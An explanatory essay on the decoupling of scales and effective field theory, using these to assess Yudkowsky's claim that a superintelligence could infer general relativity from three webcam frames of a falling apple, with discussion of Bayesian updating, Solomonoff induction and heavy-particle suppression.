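# Decoupling of scales and whether everyday observation can reveal fundamental physics

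## The question and the physics it needs

Physical processes at everyday sizes and energies depend very little on what happens at far smaller sizes and far higher energies. Physicists call this the decoupling of scales, and much of science depends on it. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted gallium, scandium and germanium decades before anyone discovered the electron, and engineers build bridges without a theory of quarks. In *An Introduction to Effective Field Theory*, Burgess treats it as a basic fact of nature that most short-distance detail does not affect longer-distance phenomena, and says this makes scientific progress possible, because otherwise scientists would have to understand every scale at once.

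A well-known thought experiment about artificial intelligence seems to suggest otherwise. In the short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) claimed that a superintelligence watching the world through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The claim still circulates. Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script. Yet nothing in those three frames happens at high energy. If low-energy events barely depend on high-energy laws, it is not obvious how a few pictures of an apple could point towards any deep law. How much fundamental physics could an ideal observer recover from ordinary observation, and what exactly would prevent it from recovering the rest?

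### Energy and distance

The energy scale of a process is the energy per particle involved in it. The usual unit is the electronvolt (eV), the energy an electron gains when a potential difference of one volt accelerates it. One eV is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

The energy per particle matters a good deal here. A 100-gram apple that has fallen one metre has about one joule of kinetic energy, or 6 × 10¹⁸ eV, roughly a million times the energy of a single proton in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre accelerator near Geneva. But the apple's energy is spread over some 6 × 10²⁵ protons and neutrons, so each has only about 10⁻⁷ eV. Larkoski, in *Elementary Particle Physics*, makes the same comparison with a flying mosquito, which contains about 10²⁰ protons but has the same kinetic energy as one LHC proton.

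Energy converts to distance through two constants of nature. Planck's reduced constant, ħ, links energy to time: as Tong, in *Particle Physics*, a set of lectures given at CERN, explains, a process of energy E typically takes a time ħ/E. Multiply by the speed of light, c, and the result is a length:

length ≈ ħc / E

The Particle Data Group (2026) lists ħc as 197.327 MeV fm, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ eV m. Dividing this by a photon energy of 2 eV gives a length of about 10⁻⁷ metres. The light's actual wavelength is 2π times longer, around 600 nanometres, so the formula is good only for orders of magnitude. Higher energy means a shorter wavelength, and a wave cannot resolve detail much finer than its wavelength, so seeing smaller things requires more energy per particle.

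| Process or particle | Energy per particle | ħc / E |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal motion at room temperature | 0.025 eV | 8 × 10⁻⁶ m |
| Visible light | 2 eV | 10⁻⁷ m |
| Chemical reactions | a few eV | 5 × 10⁻⁸ m |
| Atomic nuclei | 10⁶ eV | 2 × 10⁻¹³ m |
| Top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle | 1.7 × 10¹¹ eV | 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| Planck scale | 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m |

The thermal figure is room temperature, about 293 kelvin, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, which Fergus Wilson (2013) gives as 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. The top quark's figure is its mass, converted to an energy using E = mc². At the Planck scale, quantum mechanics and gravity both matter, and Tong thinks space and time probably stop making sense there. The table's value for the Planck energy follows *Units, numbers and conventions*; Tong's value is about five times smaller because his definition includes a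 factor of 8π under a square root. The top quark's energy is eleven powers of ten above that of a webcam's light, and the Planck scale is at least sixteen powers of ten above the top quark on either definition.

The last column holds for light and for particles moving close to the speed of light. Slow, massive particles reach shorter distances at the same energy because they carry more momentum. For example, it takes 13.6 eV to pull the electron away from the proton in a hydrogen atom. At that energy, ħc/E gives 15 nanometres, which is hundreds of times too large for an atom. Dividing ħ by the electron's momentum, √(2mE), gives a better estimate. With an electron mass of 511,000 eV, the result is 0.053 nanometres, the textbook radius of the hydrogen atom. Chemistry therefore takes place at atomic distances with energies of only a few electronvolts, which matters for the discussion of quantum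 mechanics below.

### Fields, Lagrangians and coupling constants

Modern physics describes the contents of the world as fields. Tong describes a field as something like a fluid that fills all of space, with a value at every point that can change over time. The electric and magnetic fields are the familiar examples, and their ripples are light. In quantum mechanics, such ripples come in discrete lumps, which are particles. A photon is a ripple of the electromagnetic field, and every electron in the universe is a ripple of the same electron field.

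A Lagrangian is a formula that encodes how a system moves. For an apple of mass m at height h, falling at speed v, it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

L = ½mv² − mgh

For any imaginable path between a given start and finish, one can add up L moment by moment. The apple follows the path for which a slight change of route leaves the total unchanged, to a first approximation. This rule gives Newton's equation of motion and, from it, a constant downward acceleration g. Particle physicists use the same procedure with fields in place of the height h. Woithe, Wiener and Van der Veken remark in an article for school teachers that the Lagrangian of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and of every force except gravity, fits on a coffee mug in its shortest notation.

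Some terms in a Lagrangian describe a field rippling on its own, and others describe fields acting on one another. Each interaction term is multiplied by a coupling constant, a number that sets the strength of the interaction. Larkoski's example is Newton's constant G. If G were larger, the same two masses would attract each other more strongly. The form of the formula does not determine such numbers, so experimenters have to measure them. Tong says nobody understands why the particle masses, which are also constants in the Lagrangian, have the values they do.

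The g in the apple's Lagrangian is one of these measured constants. In Newton's theory it equals GM/R², where M is the Earth's mass and R its radius. Someone who drops things in a closed room can measure g very well and learn nothing about M or R separately. Only the slight weakening of gravity with height would help, and over one metre that amounts to 3 parts in ten million. Decoupling works in much the same way, in that the remote physics contributes to the value of a constant and its other observable effects are small.

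### Prior, likelihood and posterior

"Bayesian" is Yudkowsky's word for the superintelligence in the thought experiment. A Bayesian reasoner starts by giving each hypothesis a prior, which is its probability before the data are seen. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives each hypothesis's posterior, its probability after the data are seen.

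Suppose a reasoner considers only three hypotheses about falling objects and then sees the apple drop further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The numbers here are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects fall at a steady speed | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| Newtonian gravity | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.88 |
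| General relativity | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.10 |

The probability of general relativity has doubled, although the frames contain nothing recognisably relativistic. It rose because a rival to both Newton's theory and Einstein's predicted the frames poorly. Newton's and Einstein's theories predicted them equally well, so the odds between Newton and Einstein are still nine to one, as they were before the apple fell. Any number of further frames that the two theories predicted equally well would leave those odds unchanged.

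In reality, the two likelihoods are not exactly equal, because the two theories predict very slightly different positions for the apple. Yudkowsky accepts that data carry no information about a quantity if they are completely uncorrelated with it. The dispute is over how far the correlation is from zero and whether a camera could ever detect it.

### What "infer" can mean

Part of the disagreement over the apple is about what "infer" means. To infer a theory might mean to list it among the possibilities, to rank it above its competitors, or to fix the values of its constants well enough to calculate with it. These tasks require very different amounts of evidence.

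Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics, a hedge that readers often drop. On this wording, the reasoner lists general relativity and gives it some weight, which is roughly its position in the table above. In a long 2023 reply, the computational physicist who writes as titotal took the claim to be stronger. On titotal's reading, three frames of the apple should give Newtonian gravity a high probability, and one frame of the apple with one of a blade of grass should give general relativity a decently high one. Titotal acknowledges the weaker reading but sets it aside, arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations. For titotal, the test is whether the reasoner could use what it had learned to achieve anything.

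Yudkowsky is right about the wording, since the hedge is in the text. But a reasoner that works through every short mathematical theory in turn has general relativity on its list before the camera is switched on, so if the weaker reading claims only that the theory is listed, the apple is irrelevant. The frames matter only so far as they make the theory more probable, and in the example they did so by ruling out a crude rival, without favouring Einstein's theory over Newton's.

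Determining the values of constants is harder still. In the closed room, even a perfect measurement of g gives only the combination GM/R², not G, M and R separately. A video adds a further difficulty because it records distances in pixels and times in frames, rather than in metres and seconds. The reasoner cannot put a value on g unless it can work out the size of the apple and the frame rate of the camera.

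### Three targets and what hides them

At least three parts of fundamental physics do not show up in a video of an apple: particles too heavy for anyone to have found, relativity, and quantum mechanics. Decoupling in the strict sense hides only the heavy particles. Low speeds and weak gravity hide relativity, and the large size of objects hides quantum mechanics.

A process with energy well below a particle's mass cannot produce that particle. The particle still has an indirect influence, but Hartmann, writing on the philosophy of effective field theories, says this is absorbed into a few parameters of the low-energy theory. Physicists measure those parameters, so the measured values already include the heavy particle's contribution, and nothing in them distinguishes that contribution from the rest. *Effective Field Theory* (Georgi, 1993) states that any remaining influence shrinks as a power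 of E/M, the energy of the process divided by the mass of the particle. For visible light and a particle of 10¹¹ eV, that ratio is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and its square is 4 × 10⁻²².

Relativity can look like the same case, partly because physicists use the same words for it. An effective theory keeps only what matters in a chosen range of conditions, and *The Standard Model effective field theory at work* (2023) gives as a common example Newtonian mechanics, which is the effective theory of special relativity at small energies and velocities. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2020) explains that one can build such theories on gaps in length, time or velocity as well as in energy. Georgi also uses the Newtonian example, but only to introduce the general trick of setting small quantities to zero. He then presents the removal of particles too heavy to produce as the special feature of the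 quantum version.

The difference is substantive because relativity has no energy threshold. Light travels at c whatever its energy, so the 2 eV photons that enter the webcam are as relativistic as anything at the LHC. General relativity already governs the apple. Its departures from Newton are small because the apple is slow and the Earth's gravity is weak, and their size doesn't depend on any unknown mass. At 4.4 metres per second, the apple's speed after a one-metre drop, (v/c)² is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A sufficiently good instrument could detect such effects without higher energies. Even a strong decoupling argument against detecting unknown particles therefore doesn't apply to relativity.

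Whether quantum effects are noticeable depends on how ħ divided by an object's momentum compares with the object's size. For a falling apple, this length is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ metres, far smaller than the apple. For the electron in hydrogen it is 0.053 nanometres, as large as the atom itself, and quantum effects dominate. The electron's energy is only a few electronvolts, so low energy cannot be what hides quantum mechanics. It may hardly be hidden at all. *The quantum mechanical foundations of philosophy* argues that many of the most familiar features of our surroundings stem directly from relativistic quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists write the Standard Model. The apple's path through the air looks entirely classical, but the existence of solid apples may depend on quantum mechanics.

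## The case that a perfect reasoner needs very little data

The claim about the apple is part of a broader argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence. He thinks humans extract only a tiny part of the information their senses offer. In *That Alien Message*, he says that even Einstein was a million light-years short of using sensory data efficiently, and imagines a civilisation that uses it more efficiently.

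### A physics guessed from still pictures

People in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one about every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes look synchronised only from Earth. People treat brighter and dimmer as the two values of a bit, and notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the group before it and that the message roughly starts to repeat after 16,384 bits. They conclude that a picture is arriving row by row, with 512 cells to a row and four 8-bit colour values in each cell. The stars stop after 256 rows, having sent 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits in about seven weeks.

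The second grid arrives ten years later, and the civilisation spends the decade studying the first. Two models remain plausible. In one, the grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, the grid is a cellular automaton, an array of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to choose the five-dimensional model, because they fit small movements in that space and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid supplies second derivatives, or accelerations, and leads to a major revision of the proposed laws of motion. The fourth adds little because third derivatives don't matter much, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

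To guard against overfitting, the civilisation occasionally shows the first 32 rows to gifted students who have never seen the data, and scores their models on the remaining 224. It also distrusts complicated models that fit the whole picture closely. But the story is fiction, and Yudkowsky decided in advance that the aliens' physics would be simple enough to guess. The guessers also start with calculus, vector spaces and a developed physics of their own. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians would have invented these tools anyway, much as Riemann worked out curved geometry before Einstein needed it.

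The story's moral concerns a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple. By the third frame, it would have general relativity "under direct consideration", though it might rank the theory below Newtonian mechanics. One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass, because the droop indicates a downward pull without any motion. Yudkowsky adds that our own civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

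The third frame matters for the same reason as the third grid. Two positions give a speed, and three give an acceleration:

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

If the apple starts from rest in the first frame of a video running at 60 frames per second, it has dropped 1.36 millimetres by the second frame and 5.45 by the third, and the formula gives 9.8 metres per second squared. But three frames cannot show that the acceleration is constant, because a quadratic curve passes through any three points. The reasoner needs a fourth position to test the rule that distance grows as the square of time, unless it already knows that the apple started from rest.

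### From the apple to relativity

Yudkowsky gave the intermediate steps in *Changing the Definition of Science* (2008), an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences. The reasoner in this essay watches an apple fall for the first time and is not limited to three frames. It observes that the apple's position varies with the square of time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws.

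Yudkowsky's reasoner then finds fault with Newton's theory, in which the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space with no delay. If the Sun moved, the pull on the Earth would change at once. Physicists call this action at a distance. A reasoner that expects influences to pass from each point to its neighbours will look for a theory in which gravity takes time to travel. Yudkowsky's reasoner supposes that there is a universal speed limit, and requires the laws of physics to take the same form for all observers in steady relative motion, who must also agree on the limit. These assumptions lead to special relativity, which is incompatible with Newton's instantaneous gravity. The reasoner therefore needs a new theory of gravity, and it considers that general relativity "might be worth testing".

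Only the first step uses the apple. The others depend on ideas about what a good law looks like, which the reasoner could have applied without the video. The reasoner could also go wrong at many points in these steps. A one-metre fall shows a constant pull, which is far from establishing an inverse-square law that also covers planets. A finite speed also need not be the same for every observer. Sound travels through air at a finite speed, yet observers moving through the air measure different speeds for it. Each alternative of this kind reduces the probability left for general relativity. The chain plausibly explains how a mind could think of the theory, but it gives no estimate of how probable the theory would then be, and the conclusion that it deserves a test is modest.

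Yudkowsky trusts this style of reasoning partly because a human, Einstein, did something similar. According to *Einstein's Speed*, an essay from the same series, Einstein had almost no data on how gravity departs from Newton's theory except a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which Yudkowsky believes Einstein used only as a check at the end. Einstein started from the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, and later extended it to acceleration. He also used the fact that inertial mass, an object's resistance to being accelerated, always equals gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. He looked for the simplest theory with the right properties, and that theory gave the correct drift for Mercury.

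In Yudkowsky's Bayesian interpretation, Einstein learned the general character of physical law from the known laws and used it to predict the next one. Yudkowsky imagines other Earths where physicists add one correction after another to Newton's theory until somebody unifies the corrections. People there insist that even a perfect Bayesian could not have found the final equations from Mercury's orbit alone.

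This is a good argument against counting only observations of gravity as evidence about gravity, but it gives less support to the claim about the apple. The other laws Einstein used also came from data. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity, magnetism and light, summarize decades of laboratory work, and a reasoner with three frames doesn't have them. Yudkowsky accepts that Einstein was still "data-driven" and made better use of existing data, so Einstein's example shows efficient use of a large body of evidence. Yudkowsky also warns that people remember whoever reached the answer first from the least evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed.

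### Solomonoff induction

When Yudkowsky calls human science inefficient, he is comparing it with Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for it as a combination of Bayesian reasoning and algorithmic information theory, the field that measures complexity by the length of computer programs.

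1. Write everything observed as one long string of bits. For a webcam, this is the colour of every pixel in every frame.
2. Take as hypotheses all computer programs that read the string so far and output a probability for the next bit. A program for a fair coin always outputs one half.
3. Give a program that is L bits long a prior of about 2⁻ᴸ. A 1,000-bit program therefore starts 1,024 times as probable as a 1,010-bit one.
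4. As bits arrive, turn the priors into posteriors in the usual way. A program's likelihood is the probability it gave to those bits.
5. Predict the next bit by averaging all the programs' answers, weighted by their posteriors.

As a technical restriction, no program may begin with another complete program. Without it, the priors would add up to infinity, because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit while each program's prior only halves.

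Logarithms make the trade-off easier to see. Define the surprise of an observation as −log₂ of the probability the program gave it, so that each toss of a fair coin costs one bit of surprise. Before rescaling, a program's weight is then

log₂(weight) = −(length in bits) − (total surprise in bits)

A program that is 500 bits longer than its rival overtakes it once its better predictions have saved more than 500 bits of surprise.

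The main guarantee follows almost at once. Let M(x) be the probability that the whole weighted mixture gives to a string x, and P(x) the probability that one particular program gives to it. The mixture contains that program with weight 2⁻ᴸ, so

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴸ P(x)

The mixture's total surprise can therefore never exceed the program's by more than L bits, however long the string grows. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue by Yudkowsky, applies this bound to a human infant. If the infant's innate wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program, an ideal inductor watching the same scene can accumulate at most 75 megabytes more surprise than the infant over a lifetime. The dialogue's imaginary webcam delivers about 4 gigabits a second, so the inductor could make up the difference very quickly.

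The theorem guarantees only good prediction. Suppose one program contains general relativity, another contains Newton's laws, and both predict the same pixels. The inequality still holds if the inductor forecasts the next frame very accurately while giving general relativity hardly any weight. Whether simplicity could break such a tie is a separate question.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction because it requires running every possible program, including those that never finish, and no general method can identify those. The priors also depend on the choice of programming language, as Arbital acknowledges. Translating a program from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with a lot of data but could matter when relevant evidence is scarce.

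However, the ideal is very demanding as a statement of what is possible in principle. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky describes it as simulating every possible universe with simple physics and searching for those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. Any bit even slightly correlated with a feature of the environment would then be evidence about that feature.

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to what finite data can reveal, and states it precisely. One additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability p predict a 0 and all the others predict a 1. With probability p the bit is 0 and eliminates a share 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it is 1 and eliminates a share p. The expected loss is

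p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half, and then equals one half. A surprising bit can do far more. If p is 0.99, a 1 eliminates 99 per cent of the probability, but that happens only one time in a hundred, and the expected loss is about 2 per cent.

At the best possible rate, 20 bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million, and 3,000 bits are enough to pick out one from roughly 10⁹⁰³. Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the mathematics puts the limit on inference near human performance, though people who hear that there is a limit tend to assume it is there. The essay compares this limit to the power of a supernova, which is finite but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

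### How many bits three frames hold

A high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels. With 8 bits each for red, green and blue, the sums come out like this:

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| One uncompressed frame | 49,766,400 |
| Three uncompressed frames | 149,299,200 |
| The laws of physics, at four kilobytes | about 32,000 |
| The equations of general relativity, on defenders' estimates | a few thousand |
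| The apple's position in three frames, to a hundredth of a pixel | about 100 |

The third row uses the figure of "a few kilobytes" for the laws of physics from the Arbital dialogue. The estimate for general relativity comes from defenders of the apple claim on internet forums, who have in mind a short program in a language such as Python. They may be optimistic, but even a 500-line program, at 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, would take 160,000 bits. That is about a thousandth of what the three frames contain, so the amount of data is clearly not the obstacle.

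Much of that data is also easy to use. An uncompressed stream of pixel values nearly repeats every three bytes and again every 1,920 triplets, which suggests a grid with three channels, much as the flickering stars did. A short program that models a lit red sphere in three dimensions will then describe the shading more compactly than one that paints coloured patches on a flat surface. Ordinary video files are compressed, so a reasoner given one would first have to work out the compression scheme. Even titotal accepts that two images of a slightly rotated apple could reveal a solid object, since points near the middle shift further than points near the edge and new patches of skin come into view on one side.

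The raw bit count also overstates the useful information. Yudkowsky points out that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and the second and third frames mostly repeat the first. Random noise from the camera's sensor doesn't compress, but it carries almost no information about gravity. If noise filled the lowest two bits of every 8-bit value, it would account for 37 million of the 149 million bits. Titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on, which records little more useful information than a Game Boy camera would.

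The last row of the table is a problem for the claim. Locating the apple to a hundredth of a pixel takes about 17 bits vertically and 18 horizontally, or a little over 100 bits for three frames. If general relativity takes a few thousand bits to specify, 100 bits are on average too few to identify it. The rest has to come from other parts of the picture. Some defenders argue that shadows, reflections and colour fringes could lead a reasoner to the laws of light, and from there to relativity. The argument then depends on what a webcam records about light, and the apple's fall becomes a minor part of it.

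Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for data with no correlation to the quantity in question. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who learns that the first of three siblings is male and the second female. However intelligent they are, they still have only even odds of guessing the third sibling's sex. The essay calls the apple a less clear-cut case, and the correlation there is indeed tiny rather than zero. But a webcam rounds the brightness of each colour to one of 256 levels, so a correlation too weak to change the rounded values is of no use.

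Yudkowsky is also less confident about real minds than the apple example suggests. Near the end of *That Alien Message*, he admits he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come remotely close to using its sensory information efficiently.

### Later versions of the claim

Frost's 2024 animated adaptation leaves out the apple but keeps the grids and the limit on what a bit can do. It states that limit a little too strongly, as a rule that each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty. In this version, the civilisation gets about sixteen million bits from four grids. The adaptation is also more explicit that the scientists start by assuming the data follow mathematical patterns and that these patterns tend to be simple.

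People still argue about Yudkowsky's original sentence. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI cited it as "Exhibit A" that he and others overstate what intelligence alone can achieve. Some defenders go further than Yudkowsky did, saying a few minutes of ordinary video would be enough to work out Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics as well.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an entry in the book's online supplement, takes a softer position and does not mention the apple or the three frames. It accepts that even very intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for experimental results, but argues that better thinking reduces the need for experiments because existing observations sometimes already contain the answer. It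 adds that a clever reasoner can also find faster tests, or build a device that works whichever theory is true.

Einstein is again the main example, and according to the entry, the book makes a similar point by comparing him with Newton, Kepler and Brahe. According to the supplement, it took eight years for general relativity to be tested on new data, photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. (Counting from the finished equations of November 1915, it took three and a half years.) The supplement's argument is that the delay held up no real progress, because the theory already accounted for the motion of Mercury and careful thinkers could see that it was right.

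This position is much easier to defend than the one about the apple. The data on Mercury's orbit were old, but Newton's and Einstein's theories disagreed about the orbit by an amount astronomers could measure, and the data had taken generations of observation to collect.

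## The case from effective field theory: why heavy particles leave almost no trace at low energy

As with Mercury's orbit, whether observation can reveal an undiscovered heavy particle depends on how much the particle changes the result and how precisely we can measure that change. Physicists can calculate the size of the change using an effective field theory (EFT). An EFT includes only the particles that can be produced below a chosen energy, and represents the effects of everything heavier with adjustable coefficients. Its cutoff, Λ, is the energy above which physicists stop trusting the theory.

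### Exchanging a heavy particle

In quantum field theory, particles exert forces on each other by exchanging other particles. Two electrons, for instance, repel each other by exchanging photons. Suppose instead that two light particles exchange a heavy one of mass M, to which each of them couples with strength g. Physicists usually choose units in which ħ and c equal one, so that mass, momentum and energy all come in electronvolts. The strength of the interaction is then proportional to

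g² / (M² − p²)

where p is the momentum that the heavy particle carries across. If p is much smaller than M, this expands into a series:

g² / (M² − p²) = (g² / M²)(1 + p²/M² + p⁴/M⁴ + …)

The leading term, g²/M², is the same at every momentum. A force with this property acts only at a point, as Kaplan explains in *Five lectures on effective field theory*. The true range of the force is about ħc/M, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres for a mass of 10¹¹ eV, but waves of low momentum cannot resolve such a short distance. At low momentum, a contact force with one adjustable number can therefore replace the heavy particle.

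That number gives an experimenter only the ratio of g to M. A particle with twice the mass and twice the coupling would produce the same contact force. To find M separately, the experimenter has to detect the next term, p²/M², which depends on the momentum p.

| Momentum exchanged | First correction to the contact force, for M = 10¹¹ eV |
|---|---|
| 1 eV | 10⁻²² |
| 10⁶ eV | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁹ eV | 10⁻⁴ |
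| 10¹⁰ eV | 10⁻² |
| 5 × 10¹⁰ eV | 0.25 |

Repeating the measurement doesn't help much at the top of the table. Averaging N independent measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √N. If each measurement had an error as large as the contact force, an experimenter would need about 10⁴⁴ measurements to detect the correction at 1 eV, and about 10⁴ at 10¹⁰ eV. Close to M, the series breaks down because its terms no longer shrink, but at those energies a collider can make the particle, so there is no need to infer it.

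A version of the same effect appears in classical electrostatics. Manohar (2018), in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, considers a cluster of electric charges with a typical spacing a, and an observer at a much larger distance r. The potential is a sum of terms that shrink as powers of a/r. The total charge gives the leading term, and finer details of the arrangement give the later ones. For charges one nanometre apart and an observer one metre away, the first two corrections are of order 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁸. To estimate a, the observer needs very accurate measurements from far away, but much less accurate ones are enough from nearby.

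Manohar points out that if each charge in the cluster is really a tight clump of smaller charges, a distant observer could in principle discover the clumps from patterns in the coefficients. Such a pattern is much easier to find if the observer already knows that there is a smaller scale to look for. An ideal reasoner could therefore use intelligence and background knowledge to learn more from the coefficients, but only from those that someone has measured.

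### Loops and Wilson's averaging

Decoupling is easy to show for the exchange of a single particle, but quantum field theory also includes loops, in which particles appear and vanish within a process. For example, a photon can turn briefly into an electron and its antiparticle, then back into a photon. The particles in a loop can be far heavier than the available energy would normally allow, and the calculation adds up contributions from every momentum, however large. High-energy physics therefore enters every low-energy process, and many of the sums are infinite, so it isn't obvious that decoupling still holds.

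The physicist Kenneth Wilson found a way to handle the problem while working on magnets and other systems near a change of phase. Manohar's 1996 lectures, *Effective Field Theories*, start with an earlier idea of Leo Kadanoff's. Kadanoff considered a grid of atoms, each with a spin of +1 or −1, in which neighbouring spins tend to line up. He grouped the spins into squares of four and replaced each square with its average. The new grid has a quarter as many variables and twice the spacing. It also needs a new rule for how neighbouring blocks influence one another, chosen so that all large-scale predictions stay the same. After ten rounds, each block stands for 4¹⁰ spins, or about a million.

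The trouble is that the rule becomes more complicated at every round. Wilson's improvement was to sort the fluctuations by wavelength instead of by position. In a field theory, the procedure goes like this:

1. Begin with all fluctuations up to the cutoff Λ.
2. Sum over the effects of those in a thin slice just below Λ, which have the shortest wavelengths.
3. Adjust the constants in the Lagrangian, and add new terms where necessary, so that the predictions for longer wavelengths do not change.
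4. Lower the cutoff by the thickness of the slice and repeat.

Because each slice has both an upper and a lower limit, no infinities arise. The renormalization group equations describe how the constants change as the cutoff falls. When the cutoff is well below M, the constants and the new terms include all the effects of the heavy particle's fluctuations. Physicists call this integrating the particle out.

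Particle physicists now often get the same result another way. Georgi describes writing a second theory that leaves out the heaviest particle in the first. The physicist adjusts the second theory's constants so that the two theories agree at energies just below M, a step called matching. The physicist then uses the renormalization group to calculate the constants at the mass of the next heaviest particle, and repeats the process. Manohar's 2018 lectures call Wilson's picture old-fashioned for this purpose, because the best low-energy description may use different fields altogether. The strong force, for instance, is easier to describe at low energies with pions than with the quarks inside them. This choice changes how hard the calculation is but not how visible a heavy particle would be.

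### Counting dimensions

Averaging generates every term that the theory's symmetries allow, and there are infinitely many. The theory remains usable because almost all of these terms are tiny at low energy, and their size follows from a simple argument about units.

With ħ and c equal to one, a length is an inverse energy, so the units of every quantity reduce to some power of energy. This power is its dimension. Adding up the Lagrangian over space and time has to give a pure number. A volume of four-dimensional spacetime has dimension −4, so every term in the Lagrangian, including its coefficient, must have dimension 4. The simplest kind of field, φ, has dimension 1. The term φ⁴ therefore needs only a pure number in front of it. The term φ⁶ needs a coefficient with dimension −2, and the natural candidate is a number of ordinary size divided by Λ². In a process of energy E, the effect of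 such a term is about (E/Λ)². In general, a term whose fields and derivatives have dimension d contributes

(E/Λ)^(d−4)

The table takes E as 1 eV and Λ as 10¹¹ eV.

| Dimension d | Example | (E/Λ)^(d−4) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mass of a φ particle | 10²² | relevant |
| 4 | φ⁴, or the electric force | 1 | marginal |
| 5 | One possible source of neutrino masses | 10⁻¹¹ | irrelevant |
| 6 | φ⁶, or a contact force between matter particles | 10⁻²² | irrelevant |
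| 8 | First correction to that contact force | 10⁻⁴⁴ | irrelevant |

As the energy of observation falls, the effects of relevant terms grow, those of marginal terms stay roughly level, and those of irrelevant terms shrink. Kaplan illustrates this by doubling the wavelength of a fluctuation in the field, which makes the mass term four times as important, leaves φ⁴ the same, and makes φ⁶ a quarter as important. "Irrelevant" is a technical word here and doesn't mean that a term has zero effect.

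The contact force from the exchange of a heavy particle is an irrelevant term. If the same two particles carry electric charge, the electric force between them goes as e²/p², while the contact force goes as g²/M². For similar couplings, the ratio of the contact force to the electric force is about p²/M², or 10⁻²² at 1 eV. The correction needed to determine M separately from g is smaller than the contact force by the same ratio. An observer who cannot switch off the electric force would therefore need a precision of one part in 10⁴⁴ to measure that correction.

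Georgi turns the counting into a rule for how many terms a given accuracy requires. To reach an accuracy ε, a calculation needs terms up to about

d − 4 ≈ ln(1/ε) / ln(M/E)

For an accuracy of one part in a million with M/E equal to 10¹¹, a term matters only if its dimension exceeds four by at most 0.55, so no irrelevant term matters. At an energy of M/10, the limit rises to 6, so terms up to dimension ten matter. This rule assumes that larger terms also contribute to the process. Where a symmetry forbids them, an irrelevant term can dominate, which is how radioactive beta decay made the weak force noticeable.

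Calculations of the hydrogen atom's energy levels require more details of the underlying physics as they become more precise. The basic levels depend on the proton only through its charge. Better accuracy requires its mass, then its magnetic moment, then its radius. According to Manohar's 2018 lectures, the weak force matters only in calculations accurate to about 10⁻¹³ eV, which is less than a hundredth of a trillionth of the atom's 13.6 eV binding energy. Each proton property enters the calculation as a measured number, so no knowledge of quarks is needed.

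Loops change this counting slightly. They make marginal constants vary with the logarithm of the energy, which is why physicists call them running constants. The strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, has a coupling α of about 0.118 at 91 billion eV. Manohar gives about 0.22 at the mass of the bottom quark, around 4 billion eV. In the simplest approximation, the values at two energies μ₁ and μ₂ obey

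1/α(μ₁) − 1/α(μ₂) = (b / 2π) ln(μ₁/μ₂), with b = 11 − 2n/3

where n is the number of kinds of quark light enough to take part. With five kinds, this predicts 0.21 at the lower energy, close to the accepted value. Logarithms change slowly, so marginal terms remain noticeable over an enormous range of energies. Any influence of very heavy particles on everyday physics is therefore most likely to come through the values of such constants.

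### The Appelquist–Carazzone theorem

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone gave decoupling its standard form, a theorem about theories in which some particles have a mass M far above the masses of the rest. As *The Decoupling Theorem in Effective Scalar Field Theory* (Ball and Thorne, 1994) summarises it, light particles in a process with energy far below M behave as they would in a theory without the heavy ones, with two exceptions. The heavy particles change the masses and couplings of the light ones, and they add corrections that shrink as inverse powers of M.

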